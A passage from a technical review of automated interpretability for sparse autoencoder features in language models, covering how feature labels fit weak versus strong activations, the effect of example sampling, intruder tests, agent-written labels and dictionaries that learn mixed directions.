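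Similar tests on two other features had different faults. A feature for Hebrew script had a correlation of 0.55 with its test. The feature fires weakly on other languages with their own scripts, which is a real failure of the label, but some of its strong firings also fail the test, mostly on spaces and punctuation. The test for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, was too broad. It also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature in the dictionary, and it had a correlation of only 0.38 with the base64 feature. A low correlation is therefore a reason to read the examples before concluding that the label is wrong.

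Counting tokens is enough to check a feature that responds to a single token. Cunningham and colleagues counted the tokens in each activation range of one feature and found only apostrophes. They did the same for the entry in the model's activation vector that best represents apostrophes, and it carried different information in different ranges. Their feature doesn't fire on every apostrophe, so the label "apostrophes" is correct whenever the feature fires but can't predict which apostrophes it will fire on.

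### A blinded rating of 412 intervals

Most features have no test of this kind. Bricken and colleagues give the example of text about fantasy games, which a program cannot easily recognise. To find out whether ordinary features hold up as well as the hand-picked ones, they had one author rate a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored the 11 equal-width activation intervals separately because the team thought its earlier work had relied too much on top examples.

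For each feature or neuron, the annotator first formed an interpretation from the examples in all the intervals and from the next tokens that the unit makes more likely. He then gave points on five items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the strongly active tokens shown | 0–5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the next tokens made more likely | 0–3 |
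| If some of those next tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth item doesn't apply when the third gets full marks. The researchers considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this a very subjective judgement.

He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means that he couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. Intervals at higher activations were more consistent with the interpretation than those at lower activations.

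Only the second item in the rubric depends directly on the tokens in the interval, so activation strength directly affects only part of the score. Confidence, specificity and the effects on the next token concern the interpretation as a whole and can contribute nine points in total. If the annotator carried those ratings over from one interval to the next, an interval in which no token fitted the interpretation could still score 9 and pass as quite interpretable. A score of 12 is more reliable because it requires at least three of the five points for the tokens.

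In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the study, Bricken (2025) reports that many features were consistent over their entire range, while some were consistent over the top 60 per cent of it and then quickly became harder to interpret. He gives no numbers for either group, and the sample could hardly support precise ones. The annotator scored 412 intervals for 162 units, an average of about two and a half per unit out of a possible 11, so few units can have been scored across nearly their whole range.

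The top 60 per cent of the range may also contain very few of the firings. It would contain only about 200 of the invented exponential feature's 10,000. Bricken acknowledges that most activations fall in the less interpretable intervals, so the median of 12 describes a typical interval rather than a typical firing.

Later human studies also used examples from a wide range of activations, but gave each feature a single verdict instead of separate scores. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters inspected 30 random features from each dictionary, looking at the top 20 examples and a random selection from lower ranges. They required a clear pattern in all the top examples and throughout the random ones. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used five raters, who also saw examples from the full range, and found that three types of SAE produced similarly interpretable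 features. Single verdicts are enough to compare dictionaries, but they don't show where on the range a label stops fitting.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

By 2024, language models could rate text well enough to replace the annotator. Templeton and colleagues needed this because many features of Claude 3 Sonnet respond to ideas that have no characteristic set of tokens. They gave Claude 3 Opus a description of a feature and a passage with the active text marked, and asked it for a score from 0 to 3.

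| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the marked text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the marked text, or related to what surrounds it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the marked text |

The roughly 1,000 firings came from the data used to train the dictionary, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They plotted how often each score occurred at each activation level. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest firings were essentially all references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments and tourist attractions elsewhere. For this reason, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming the feature after the bridge.

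Most of these weak firings are obviously related to the bridge, so this is a milder failure than a neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests. Templeton and colleagues often found a similar pattern in other features, with weak activations on related concepts or generalisations of the main one. The connection can be remote, however. They describe a transport infrastructure feature that fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, but also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

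How poorly the explanation seems to fit weak firings depends on which scores count as a match. Suppose that out of 100 weak firings of some feature, 10 score 3, 25 score 2, 35 score 1 and 30 score 0. The match rate is 10 per cent if only a 3 counts, 35 per cent if a 2 is enough, and 70 per cent if a 1 is. Counting only 3s suits someone who wants to know whether the text mentions the bridge. Counting 1s is very lenient, because a vague connection with the passage is enough. The ratings also cover only text on which the feature fires, so they provide no false alarm rate. That matters more for a 1 or a 2 than for a 3, since a fair amount of ordinary travel writing is loosely related to a famous bridge.

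Templeton and colleagues also tried the reverse check on a small scale. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages and removed any English in brackets. In every case, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge itself, whatever the language, but it is little help in explaining the feature's weak activations.

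Like the Arabic and DNA features, the bridge feature was a hand-picked, easy case, and the labels of less clear-cut features probably hold up no better at weak activations. Templeton and colleagues applied the same rubric to randomly selected features and found them significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. That makes features the better unit of analysis, but a feature can easily be more specific than a neuron and still have a label that doesn't fit its weak activations.

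### Checks from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mostly looked at more features in less detail. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) replaces the label with an intruder test, in which raters pick out the passage that doesn't belong. The passages on which the feature fires come from different activation deciles. Over 56 features, human raters were right 65 per cent of the time, rising to 78 per cent in the highest deciles. Accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher in the top decile than in the weakest. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75 per cent even in the low deciles, so their weak firings clearly had something in common.

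This evidence from deciles agrees with the pattern in Bricken's thesis, where the explanations of many features hold over the whole range and others don't. Language models can also do this test. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although people mostly found the features more interpretable than the models did.

However, an intruder test cannot show that a label is right. If a feature fired strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on Alcatraz, a rater could easily find the intruder in both bands, but the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" would be wrong for every weak activation.

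*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) comes closer to the Arabic test because it compares SAE features with concepts already labeled in image and text datasets. For each concept, it takes the best-detecting feature and varies how much of the top of the activation range the detector uses. Performance was similar whatever the fraction. One explanation in the paper is that the sparsity penalty suppresses weak responses and shrinks the rest, leaving less contrast between moderate and strong activations. The result is encouraging for using activations below the peak, but these were again the best features available, and the researchers had already discarded features that activated too weakly.

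Tests with known answers are still hard to build for complex data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a paper on image models, describes this gap in evaluation. One of the more realistic datasets it discusses contains bird pictures with individual attributes swapped, but its creators designed it for a different type of model.

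## Choosing the examples from which a label is written

A feature may fire thousands of times, but an explainer usually reads only a few dozen of those firings. A researcher can give it the strongest ones, a random sample of all of them, or an equal number from each decile of activation strength. Switching between these methods takes almost no effort, but it changes how specific the label is and how far down the activation range it holds.

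### What forty examples contain

Random and decile sampling select similar examples. Suppose the explainer reads forty firings of the invented exponential feature, which has 10,000 firings and a maximum of about 9.8. The forty strongest all lie above 5.5, or 56 per cent of the maximum. Only 74 of the 10,000 exceed even half the maximum, so forty random firings have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Taking four firings from each decile gives about the same chance, because all 74 are in the top decile and only four firings are taken from it.

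Decile sampling removes chance variation in how many examples come from each decile. A random sample of forty firings contains four from the top decile on average, but one or eight would not be surprising, so two explainers could get quite different evidence about the same feature.

For a feature like this, both methods produce labels based mostly on weak and moderate firings. To cover the range more evenly, the researcher has to either draw from equal-width activation intervals, which would put nearly half of the examples above half the maximum, or add some of the strongest firings.

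A larger sample of text narrows the range of activations that a top-only explainer is given. With 100,000 firings instead of 10,000, the forty strongest would all lie above about 65 per cent of the maximum. With only 100 firings, the forty strongest would reach down to less than a fifth of the maximum, so the choice of examples matters less for very rare features.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

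Paulo and colleagues tested the three methods directly. Their wider project covered SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with between 16,000 and 262,000 features each, but this test used more than 500 features from the 131,000-feature dictionaries for Gemma's residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. As in their usual pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B wrote each label from forty passages of 32 tokens, then scored it on 100 passages that activated the feature, drawn from all ten deciles, and 100 that did not.

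The table gives the median scores for each method and, for detection, the range of the middle half of the features. Embedding takes less compute than detection and fuzzing. A small model turns the label and the passages into vectors, and the score measures how well a passage's similarity to the label separates passages where the feature is active from those where it is not.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Detection, middle half of features | Embedding |
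|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.62–0.82 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62–0.84 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.85 | 0.68 |

Random and quantile sampling gave nearly the same results, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Labels written from either kind of sample scored slightly higher on fuzzing and detection than labels written from the strongest examples. The gain in detection was 0.02, the same as from showing the explainer forty examples instead of twenty, and half as much as from replacing an 8-billion-parameter explainer with a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores vary far more between features than between methods.

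The overall scores differ little because two larger differences partly cancel. Labels written from the strongest examples had a lower false alarm rate but also a lower match rate. Their detection score of 0.72 means that the match rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 44 points, compared with 48 points for the other labels, which scored 0.74. If the false alarm rates were 5 and 12 per cent, for example, the match rates would be 49 and 60 per cent, a difference of 11 points between labels whose scores differ by only 0.02.

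For all three methods, the match rate also fell towards the deciles with the weakest firings, and it fell faster when the explainer was given only the strongest firings. The choice of examples therefore accounts for part of the decline, but not all of it, because the match rate also fell for labels written from the whole range.

However, Paulo and colleagues note that wider sampling sometimes makes a label fit the strongest firings less well. Labels written from the strongest examples also had the best embedding scores, perhaps because a short label about one topic makes a better search query than a long one meant to cover everything.

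Practice has since shifted towards wider sampling, though not everywhere. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline as taking documents from across a feature's activation distribution. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image features, tests whether adding the images with the lowest activation helps a language model predict which of two new images activates a feature more, but only for explanations that consist of images. The text descriptions in its main comparison come from top examples alone.

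### Too narrow and too broad

Two features in the appendix of Paulo and colleagues show how each method can go wrong. For one of them, the explainer that saw the strongest firings wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, with physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing as examples. The explainer that saw random firings wrote a label about spatial or temporal separation, "buffers, zones, or cushions", that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy.

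| Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers (strongest firings) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers, buffs and Buffy (whole range) | 0.95 | 0.93 |

If the scorer accepted no silent passages, these detection scores would mean the narrow label matched 48 of the 100 active passages and the wider one 86. Most of the difference probably comes from passages with "buff" or "Buffy". These words are unrelated to protection but share the same letters, so "words beginning with 'buff'" might be a better label than either. The weaker firings gave the explainer evidence for that label, but it still described them as two meanings joined by "or".

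With the other feature, random firings made the label worse. The label written from the strongest firings was about food, including leftovers and eating, serving and storing food, and it scored 0.89 on both tests. From random firings, the explainer wrote that the tokens often come before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which describes almost any English sentence. This label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, only slightly better than the 0.51 typical of a label from an unrelated feature.

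The food label's detection score of 0.89 implies that it matched at least 78 per cent of the active passages, which came equally from all ten deciles. Most of this feature's weaker firings must therefore have fitted the label, even though it was written without them. They do share a connection with food, which the explainer failed to identify among less obvious examples.

These examples show that the explainer can make a label vague and that the sample can make it narrow. They were chosen for clarity, so they don't show how often either failure happens. A researcher can check for both failures by writing a label from each kind of sample and scoring the two labels on the same passages.

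### A different dictionary, the same sampling

The decline also depends on the kind of dictionary. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one part of the model, usually a feedforward layer, from that part's input, rather than to reconstruct the input itself. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs, transcoders and "skip" transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output.

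The explainer received forty examples of each feature, four from each of ten activation quantiles. For each of about 500 features per dictionary, the scorer then judged 50 passages that activated the feature, five from each quantile, and 50 that didn't. The sampling was the same for every dictionary, so it can't explain the differences between them.

Accuracy fell towards the low quantiles for SAEs and both kinds of transcoder, but it fell more slowly for the transcoders, which also had a lower false alarm rate. For one set of dictionaries on Pythia 160M, a small research model, average detection accuracy was 70.2 per cent for the SAE, 78.7 for the transcoder and 80.9 for the skip transcoder. At these accuracies, the match rate exceeded the false alarm rate by about 40, 57 and 62 points. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder had a smaller advantage, scoring 79.6 per cent against 75.8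 for the SAE.

From the curves, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose conclude only that transcoder features are "probably" closer to having a single meaning across the full range. Their caution is justified, because quantiles rank a feature's firings only against one another. If transcoder features have fewer firings close to zero, their lowest quantile would contain relatively stronger firings, and labels would fit it better even if the features were no closer to having a single meaning. Comparing the dictionaries at equal fractions of each feature's maximum would help to separate these explanations.

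### People and less extreme examples

People also do worse when they have to generalise from the strongest examples. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a large experiment on this, although with individual units of image models, not SAE features. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly or negatively, then had to say which of two new images activated the unit more. Participants saw no label, so the test measured what they learned from the examples.

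In the easy version, the new images were almost as extreme as the reference images, and participants were right about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test for two models, keeping the reference images at the extremes but taking the new images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell nearly to chance when the reference images were synthetic pictures generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

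In a collection of a million images, 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. The reference images came from about the top 180. Units that people understood well in the easy version did not necessarily remain understandable in the harder ones, so a good result at the peak did not reliably predict results across the rest of the range.

The drop also occurred partly because both images in a pair became less extreme and so differed less from each other. This would have made the choice harder even for someone who understood the unit perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder task on the grounds that the distribution of each unit's activations has a single smooth hump, which suggests that strong and moderate activations reflect the same behaviour. This is fairly weak evidence, since responses to two different things can overlap and form one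 hump.

The percentiles don't carry over to SAE features. A feature that fires on one token in ten thousand has zero activation at the 99th percentile, and even its weakest firing lies above the 99.99th. The design is still relevant because it takes the examples from the peak and tests the explanation away from it. A person faces the same situation when reading a label written from top examples next to a token that barely activates the feature.

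Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had people judge explanations over the whole range of activations. They criticise earlier studies for showing raters only the images that activated a neuron most, which could not establish whether an explanation fitted lower activations. They propose instead measuring the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept over all images. Doing this in full, with three raters per image, would cost about $600 per explanation.

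The study reduced its cost by choosing mostly images that would strongly affect the correlation, then weighting the answers to correct for the uneven choice. This required about a thirtieth as many images as random sampling. A better way of combining noisy answers saved another factor of five, and the whole study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The best explanations came from a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat". It beat recent methods in which a language model writes a description, at least one of which works from the most activating images. The methods differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, but it suggests that a single phrase may be the wrong form for some explanations.

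### Labels written by agents

Since late 2025, several groups have replaced the single prompt with an agent, a language model that can propose a label, run experiments on the feature and revise the label. The agent can generate its own evidence, which should make the initial examples less important, but most of that evidence comes from text designed to activate the feature. Such text is likely to resemble the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

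Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, gave GPT-5 the ten strongest examples of a feature from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. GPT-5 proposed four explanations and wrote test passages that should activate the feature strongly if an explanation was right. It then accepted, rejected or revised each explanation based on the measured activations. The researchers tested ten features in each of twelve layers across three models. Averaged over the layers, the score for producing new text that activates the feature rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with SAGE's. The score for predicting activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

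Much of the improvement seems to come from making labels narrower. Neuronpedia described one feature as firing on English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and changed the label to the ending of "can't". Random passages that don't activate the feature rarely expose this kind of error. But scoring labels by whether newly written text activates the feature also favours labels that name only the strongest trigger, because a passage containing that trigger will activate the feature whatever else the feature responds to. Some of the agent's labels avoid this by stating how strongly the feature responds to different triggers. One describes a strong response to "terrestrial" and a weak one to "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list.

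*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains the explainer and judges labels in a similar way. In one of its examples, text written from the label "web development instructions" did not activate the feature, while text about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on the usual test even though none of the text newly written to match them activated the feature. For three of the eight, this may have been because the new passages began with the relevant words.

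In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, the agent also starts from top activations. It tests each label on twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve similar ones that should not, then ranks the labels on seven measures. A refined label ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the agent ranked each original against up to four refinements. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, a refinement would come first 80 per cent of the time. The individual examples are better evidence. For one feature, the agent found that a label about technology and troubleshooting had left out the main condition, informal French.

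Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, built an agent that made more use of weak activations. They first examined 50 labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline, and judged 19 to be faulty. Seven of the 19 were too broad or too narrow, which they attribute partly to writing labels without looking at lower activations. Their agent could sample from the whole activation range, and at the end of each run it checked whether the label held across quantiles.

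This did not raise the scores. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 80.9 per cent on detection and Delphi's averaged 85.1. Labels by human experts, who could use the same kinds of tools, averaged 58.0. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply, because they included the qualifications needed to cover the weaker firings. Those firings made up more than 98 per cent of the total and looked much noisier than the top examples.

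One feature supports this explanation. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent, while a human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent. Adding two rarer phrases should not stop a scorer from recognising "so far", so the scorer probably had trouble with the wording. Paulo and colleagues found that human labels for 100 features scored about as well as those from Llama 3.1 70B, so people are not generally bad at writing labels.

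The averages from Parkhamchuk and Payne do not separate weak firings from strong ones, so they do not show whether their agent improved labels for weak firings and made them less accurate elsewhere. The agent also came to imitate Delphi's style as its designers adjusted its instructions, and in one run it used 45 attempts to rephrase a label for a gain of about two points. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, labelling a dictionary of 16,000 features this way would cost about $6,000 to $28,000.

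### Which examples for which purpose

Writing a label from the strongest examples suits someone who wants to search a dictionary for a concept or give a feature a short name. The label will probably be concise and have a low false alarm rate, and its reader will mostly look at strong activations. It should not appear beside a weak activation without a warning.

Randomly sampled activations are a better basis for a label that people will read next to any token that activates the feature, since most of those activations will be weak. The explainer must be able to find a faint pattern, and the researcher should compare the label with one written from top examples in case it has become too vague. Sampling by decile serves nearly the same purpose. It works better for comparing dictionaries or explainers, because the examples for every feature then have the same mix of activation ranks and depend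 less on chance.

If a label describes what triggers an alarm that sounds only above some threshold, the examples should come from above that threshold. For the invented feature, 1,000 of the 10,000 firings exceed a threshold of 2.3. Adding random examples from the other 9,000 would only make the label broader than the alarm requires, while using only the forty strongest would leave out most of what triggers it.

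A public dictionary has readers with all of these purposes, which is a reason to mix the examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. The strongest examples show the peak clearly, and the other twenty show what else the feature does. The researchers test the labels on separate articles, using active passages from all four quarters and passages where the feature is silent but a similar one fires.

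Another option is to write separate labels for different parts of a feature's activation range. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an earlier method for image models that divides a neuron's activation range into five parts and writes an explanation for each. Writing several labels from different samples and keeping the best would take less compute. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and their agent. Some of that advantage may be luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The chosen label therefore needs a final test on passages not used to choose it.

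## Finding out why a label fails on weak activations

A low match rate in the weak bands may come from a flaw in the label, the test or the dictionary, or from how the model uses the feature, and each cause calls for a different response. Templeton and colleagues offer five explanations for why the Golden Gate Bridge feature and others like it become less specific at weak activations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may activate strongly only on central examples. The dictionary may not separate features cleanly, other concepts may interfere, or the description may be slightly wrong. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found flaws in their own tests and suggested that a feature at a slight angle to the intended concept would behave inconsistently at low activations.

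| Cause | Sign in the weak bands | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The label is slightly wrong | The texts share a pattern that the label leaves out or misdescribes | Rewrite the label and score it again |
| The test is too strict | A reader finds that many of the rejected texts fit the label | Correct the test |
| Strength tracks confidence | The concept may or may not be present, and clearer wording earlier in the text raises the activation | Keep the label, but read a weak firing as "possibly" |
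| Strength tracks closeness to a central case | The texts are plainly about something related, and clearer wording changes little | Add the related cases to the label |
| Other concepts interfere | The texts share little, and other features are strongly active on them | Give the weakest firings little weight |
| The dictionary learned a mixed direction | Many of the texts share a second concept, which disappears in a dictionary with other settings | Use a different dictionary |

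A wrong label and an over-strict test are the easiest causes to check, and researchers have found both in individual features. The label about buffers left out "buff" and "Buffy", and the DNA test rejected real DNA because of a space. After rewriting a label, the evaluator has to check that the false alarm rate hasn't risen along with the match rate.

Interference and mixed directions are harder to tell apart, because both make a feature fire when its concept is absent. Interference comes from overlap between the model's own directions, so even a feature perfectly aligned with its concept responds slightly to other concepts. A new dictionary for the same model should show the same overlap. With a mixed direction, the dictionary may be blending concepts that the model represents separately, and a dictionary with different settings may separate them.

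### Intruder tests in each decile

The intruder test, which needs no label, can show whether the texts in a band have anything in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose give a judge five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, all at strengths from the same decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The four have marks on their active tokens, and the intruder has about as many on random tokens. A judge who guessed would find the intruder 20 per cent of the time.

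The result is most useful next to the label's match rate in the same decile. Suppose a judge recognises every concept that two or more passages share, and guesses among the passages that match nothing else. The expected scores are then:

| Texts in the band | Match rate of the label | Intruder accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All share a concept that the label misses | 0% | 100% |
| Half fit the label, half share a second concept | 50% | 75% |
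| Half fit the label, half share nothing | 50% | 38% |
| None share anything | 0% | 20% |

The two middle rows have the same match rate but different causes. When the band contains two concepts, the four genuine passages often split into two pairs, leaving the intruder on its own. When half the band is noise, at least one genuine passage usually looks as out of place as the intruder. High accuracy with a low match rate therefore suggests a poor label, an overly strict test or a second concept, and the evaluator can read the passages to tell which.

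The conference version of the study extends the human ratings from 56 features to 105, and the averages are much the same. The researchers did the rating themselves, without knowing which decile they were looking at. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Accuracy was clearly better than guessing even in the weak deciles, and it fell most steeply toward them for features that were hard to interpret overall.

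The weak firings of a typical feature therefore have something in common, and a label that fits almost none of them has probably missed what they share. These dictionaries are for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They keep only the 32 strongest features at each token, which removes many of the faintest activations before the test. A dictionary that keeps those activations could do worse in its lowest decile.

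A low label score is only rough evidence that the texts have nothing in common. Across the same 105 features, human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. A low detection score alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a feature is uninterpretable.

### Weak texts among strong ones

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activate the same feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature responded only to whether one concept was present, strong and weak passages would look alike and the judge would have to guess. If strength measured degree, as it might for a feature about temperature or politeness, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. The judge should also be equally accurate whether the odd passage was the strong one or the weak one.

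Neither prediction held. Across 3,700 features, when one passage from the lowest activation decile was mixed with four from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51 per cent of the time. When one strong passage was mixed with four weak ones, it was right only about 13 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to a single meaning, and they see no clear evidence of features that measure degree.

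The asymmetry makes sense if strong passages are alike and weak ones vary. Suppose the weak passages for a bridge feature mention Alcatraz, a cable car, the Brooklyn Bridge and a lighthouse. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge has something in common with all of them, so a judge looking for the odd one out would choose one of the others. This would explain a score below 20 per cent. But weak passages would also vary if other concepts interfered, so several causes in the table could produce this result.

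A second method in the same paper found a weaker form of this result. It uses a small embedding model to measure whether a new passage is closer to a feature's other active passages than to inactive ones. Passages from the highest decile were again the easiest to separate from inactive text. Separation between deciles of the same feature reached at most 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method treats the two directions identically, so it can't confirm the asymmetry.

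### When the judge is the problem

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran intruder tests on a dictionary for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The dictionary's features fire on residues, the amino acids in a protein chain. Each trial drew its four genuine examples from a single decile, with six trials per decile. However, the paper reports each feature's average score over all its trials, so it gives no curve across deciles to compare with the one for SmolLM2. The study is useful here mainly for showing how an intruder test can go wrong.

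In the pilot run, every feature scored close to chance. Jedryszek and Crook suspected the test, so they tried it on 20 features they already knew to detect particular amino acids. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 17 per cent on these features when its answer was limited to 16 tokens, and 97 per cent when the limit was raised to 512. Without the known features, they could not have told this fault in the test from a dictionary of meaningless features.

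The repaired test mostly measured whether the marked amino acids differed. A rule that compared only those amino acids was right in 36.3 per cent of trials, compared with 34.3 per cent for the judge. When the intruder's most common marked amino acid was the same as in the genuine examples, the judge did no better than guessing. The same could happen with a text feature whose weak activations all fell on one word. The judge would easily find the intruder by looking for that word, even if the feature's strong activations depended on a context that the weak ones lacked. Using intruders that contain the same word would show whether the judge was relying on the word alone.

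The intruder can also be identified from its marks. The genuine protein examples were centred on a peak, so their middle residue was active. When the intruder's marks were placed at random, a program given only the positions of the marks found the intruder 80 per cent of the time. Jedryszek and Crook copied the marks from another genuine example onto the intruder, which reduced the program's accuracy to chance. Paulo and Belrose put random marks on their intruders and note that some features fire on several adjacent tokens, a pattern that random marks would rarely reproduce. Some of the accuracy they report could therefore come from the marks alone.

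### A direction slightly off its concept

A dictionary feature can point almost exactly in the right direction and still have many wrong firings. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a feature's direction has length one and a cosine of 0.95 with its intended concept. The part that points elsewhere then has length

√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31

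In the worst case, all of it lies along a single unrelated concept. If a is the strength of the named concept and b the strength of the unrelated one, the activation, leaving out the encoder's offset, is about

0.95a + 0.31b

If both strengths range up to 10, the unrelated concept alone can produce activations of up to about 3.1, so only activations above that require the named concept. This limit changes quickly with the angle. It is 1.4 at a cosine of 0.99 and 4.4 at a cosine of 0.90.

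How far this lowers the match rate depends on how common the two concepts are. Suppose they are equally common, never occur together and are equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10. All of the unrelated concept's firings and a third of the named concept's fall below 3.1. The label then fits 25 per cent of the firings below 3.1 and all of those above. If the unrelated concept is ten times as common, the label still fits every firing above 3.1, but it fits 3 per cent of those below and about 9 per cent overall.

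If the two concepts do occur together, the activation can reach 12.6. The strongest examples will then contain both, so a label written from them may describe the combination and fit neither concept alone.

The leftover part may also be spread over many concepts. If ten unrelated concepts, all at right angles to one another, have equal shares, each has a weight of about 0.1 and can produce an activation of at most 1 on its own. The weak band would then contain ten kinds of text. Four passages drawn from it would seldom share a concept, so an intruder test would give much the same result as for interference.

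### Dictionaries with too few active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found one way that training produces mixed directions. They generated artificial activations from known concepts, so they could compare each learned direction with the true one. Their smallest experiment used five concepts whose directions were at right angles, with an average of two present per input. A dictionary with an average of two active features per input learned all five directions exactly.

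They then started another dictionary at the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active features on average, and training moved it away from that solution. The features for four of the concepts each took on some of the fifth concept's direction if the fifth tended to occur with each of those four, and a negative amount of it if the fifth tended to be absent when they were present.

This happens because a dictionary with too few active features can't represent every concept present. It can reduce its error if each feature also includes a little of whatever usually accompanies its concept. In a larger experiment with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average, but only five features could be active at once. The dictionary's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions, so training leads to the wrong ones. Every feature in this dictionary was affected. Allowing 18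 active features also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct.

A positive mixture adds weak firings on the accompanying concept, as in the calculation above. A negative mixture lowers the activation when that concept is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature with a negative component of Harry Potter. With a weight of −0.31, a strong Harry Potter signal of 10 would subtract 3.1 from the activation. This would weaken some of the feature's firings on French poetry and stop the faintest firings, but it wouldn't add any false ones.

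Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so the evidence is indirect. Most features in a clean dictionary should have almost no overlap with the activation vector of an arbitrary token, because their concepts are absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this overlap in dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply when the number of active features fell much below 200. Dictionaries with around 200 active features also did best on more than 100 tasks that classify text using a few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public dictionaries are too sparse, because they often have fewer than 100 active features.

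They have therefore tested this cause directly in artificial data and indirectly in two small language models, but they didn't score labels by activation band. The geometry implies that mixing lowers the match rate at the weak end, but this still needs to be measured. An evaluator could train dictionaries with, say, 50 and 200 active features on the same model and compare their labels at equal fractions of each feature's maximum activation rather than by decile, since deciles could mislead here as they could with transcoders.

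The usual remedy for weak activations is to allow fewer active features. This removes many weak activations, but the result suggests that it may also give the remaining features worse directions.

### Several concepts at different strengths

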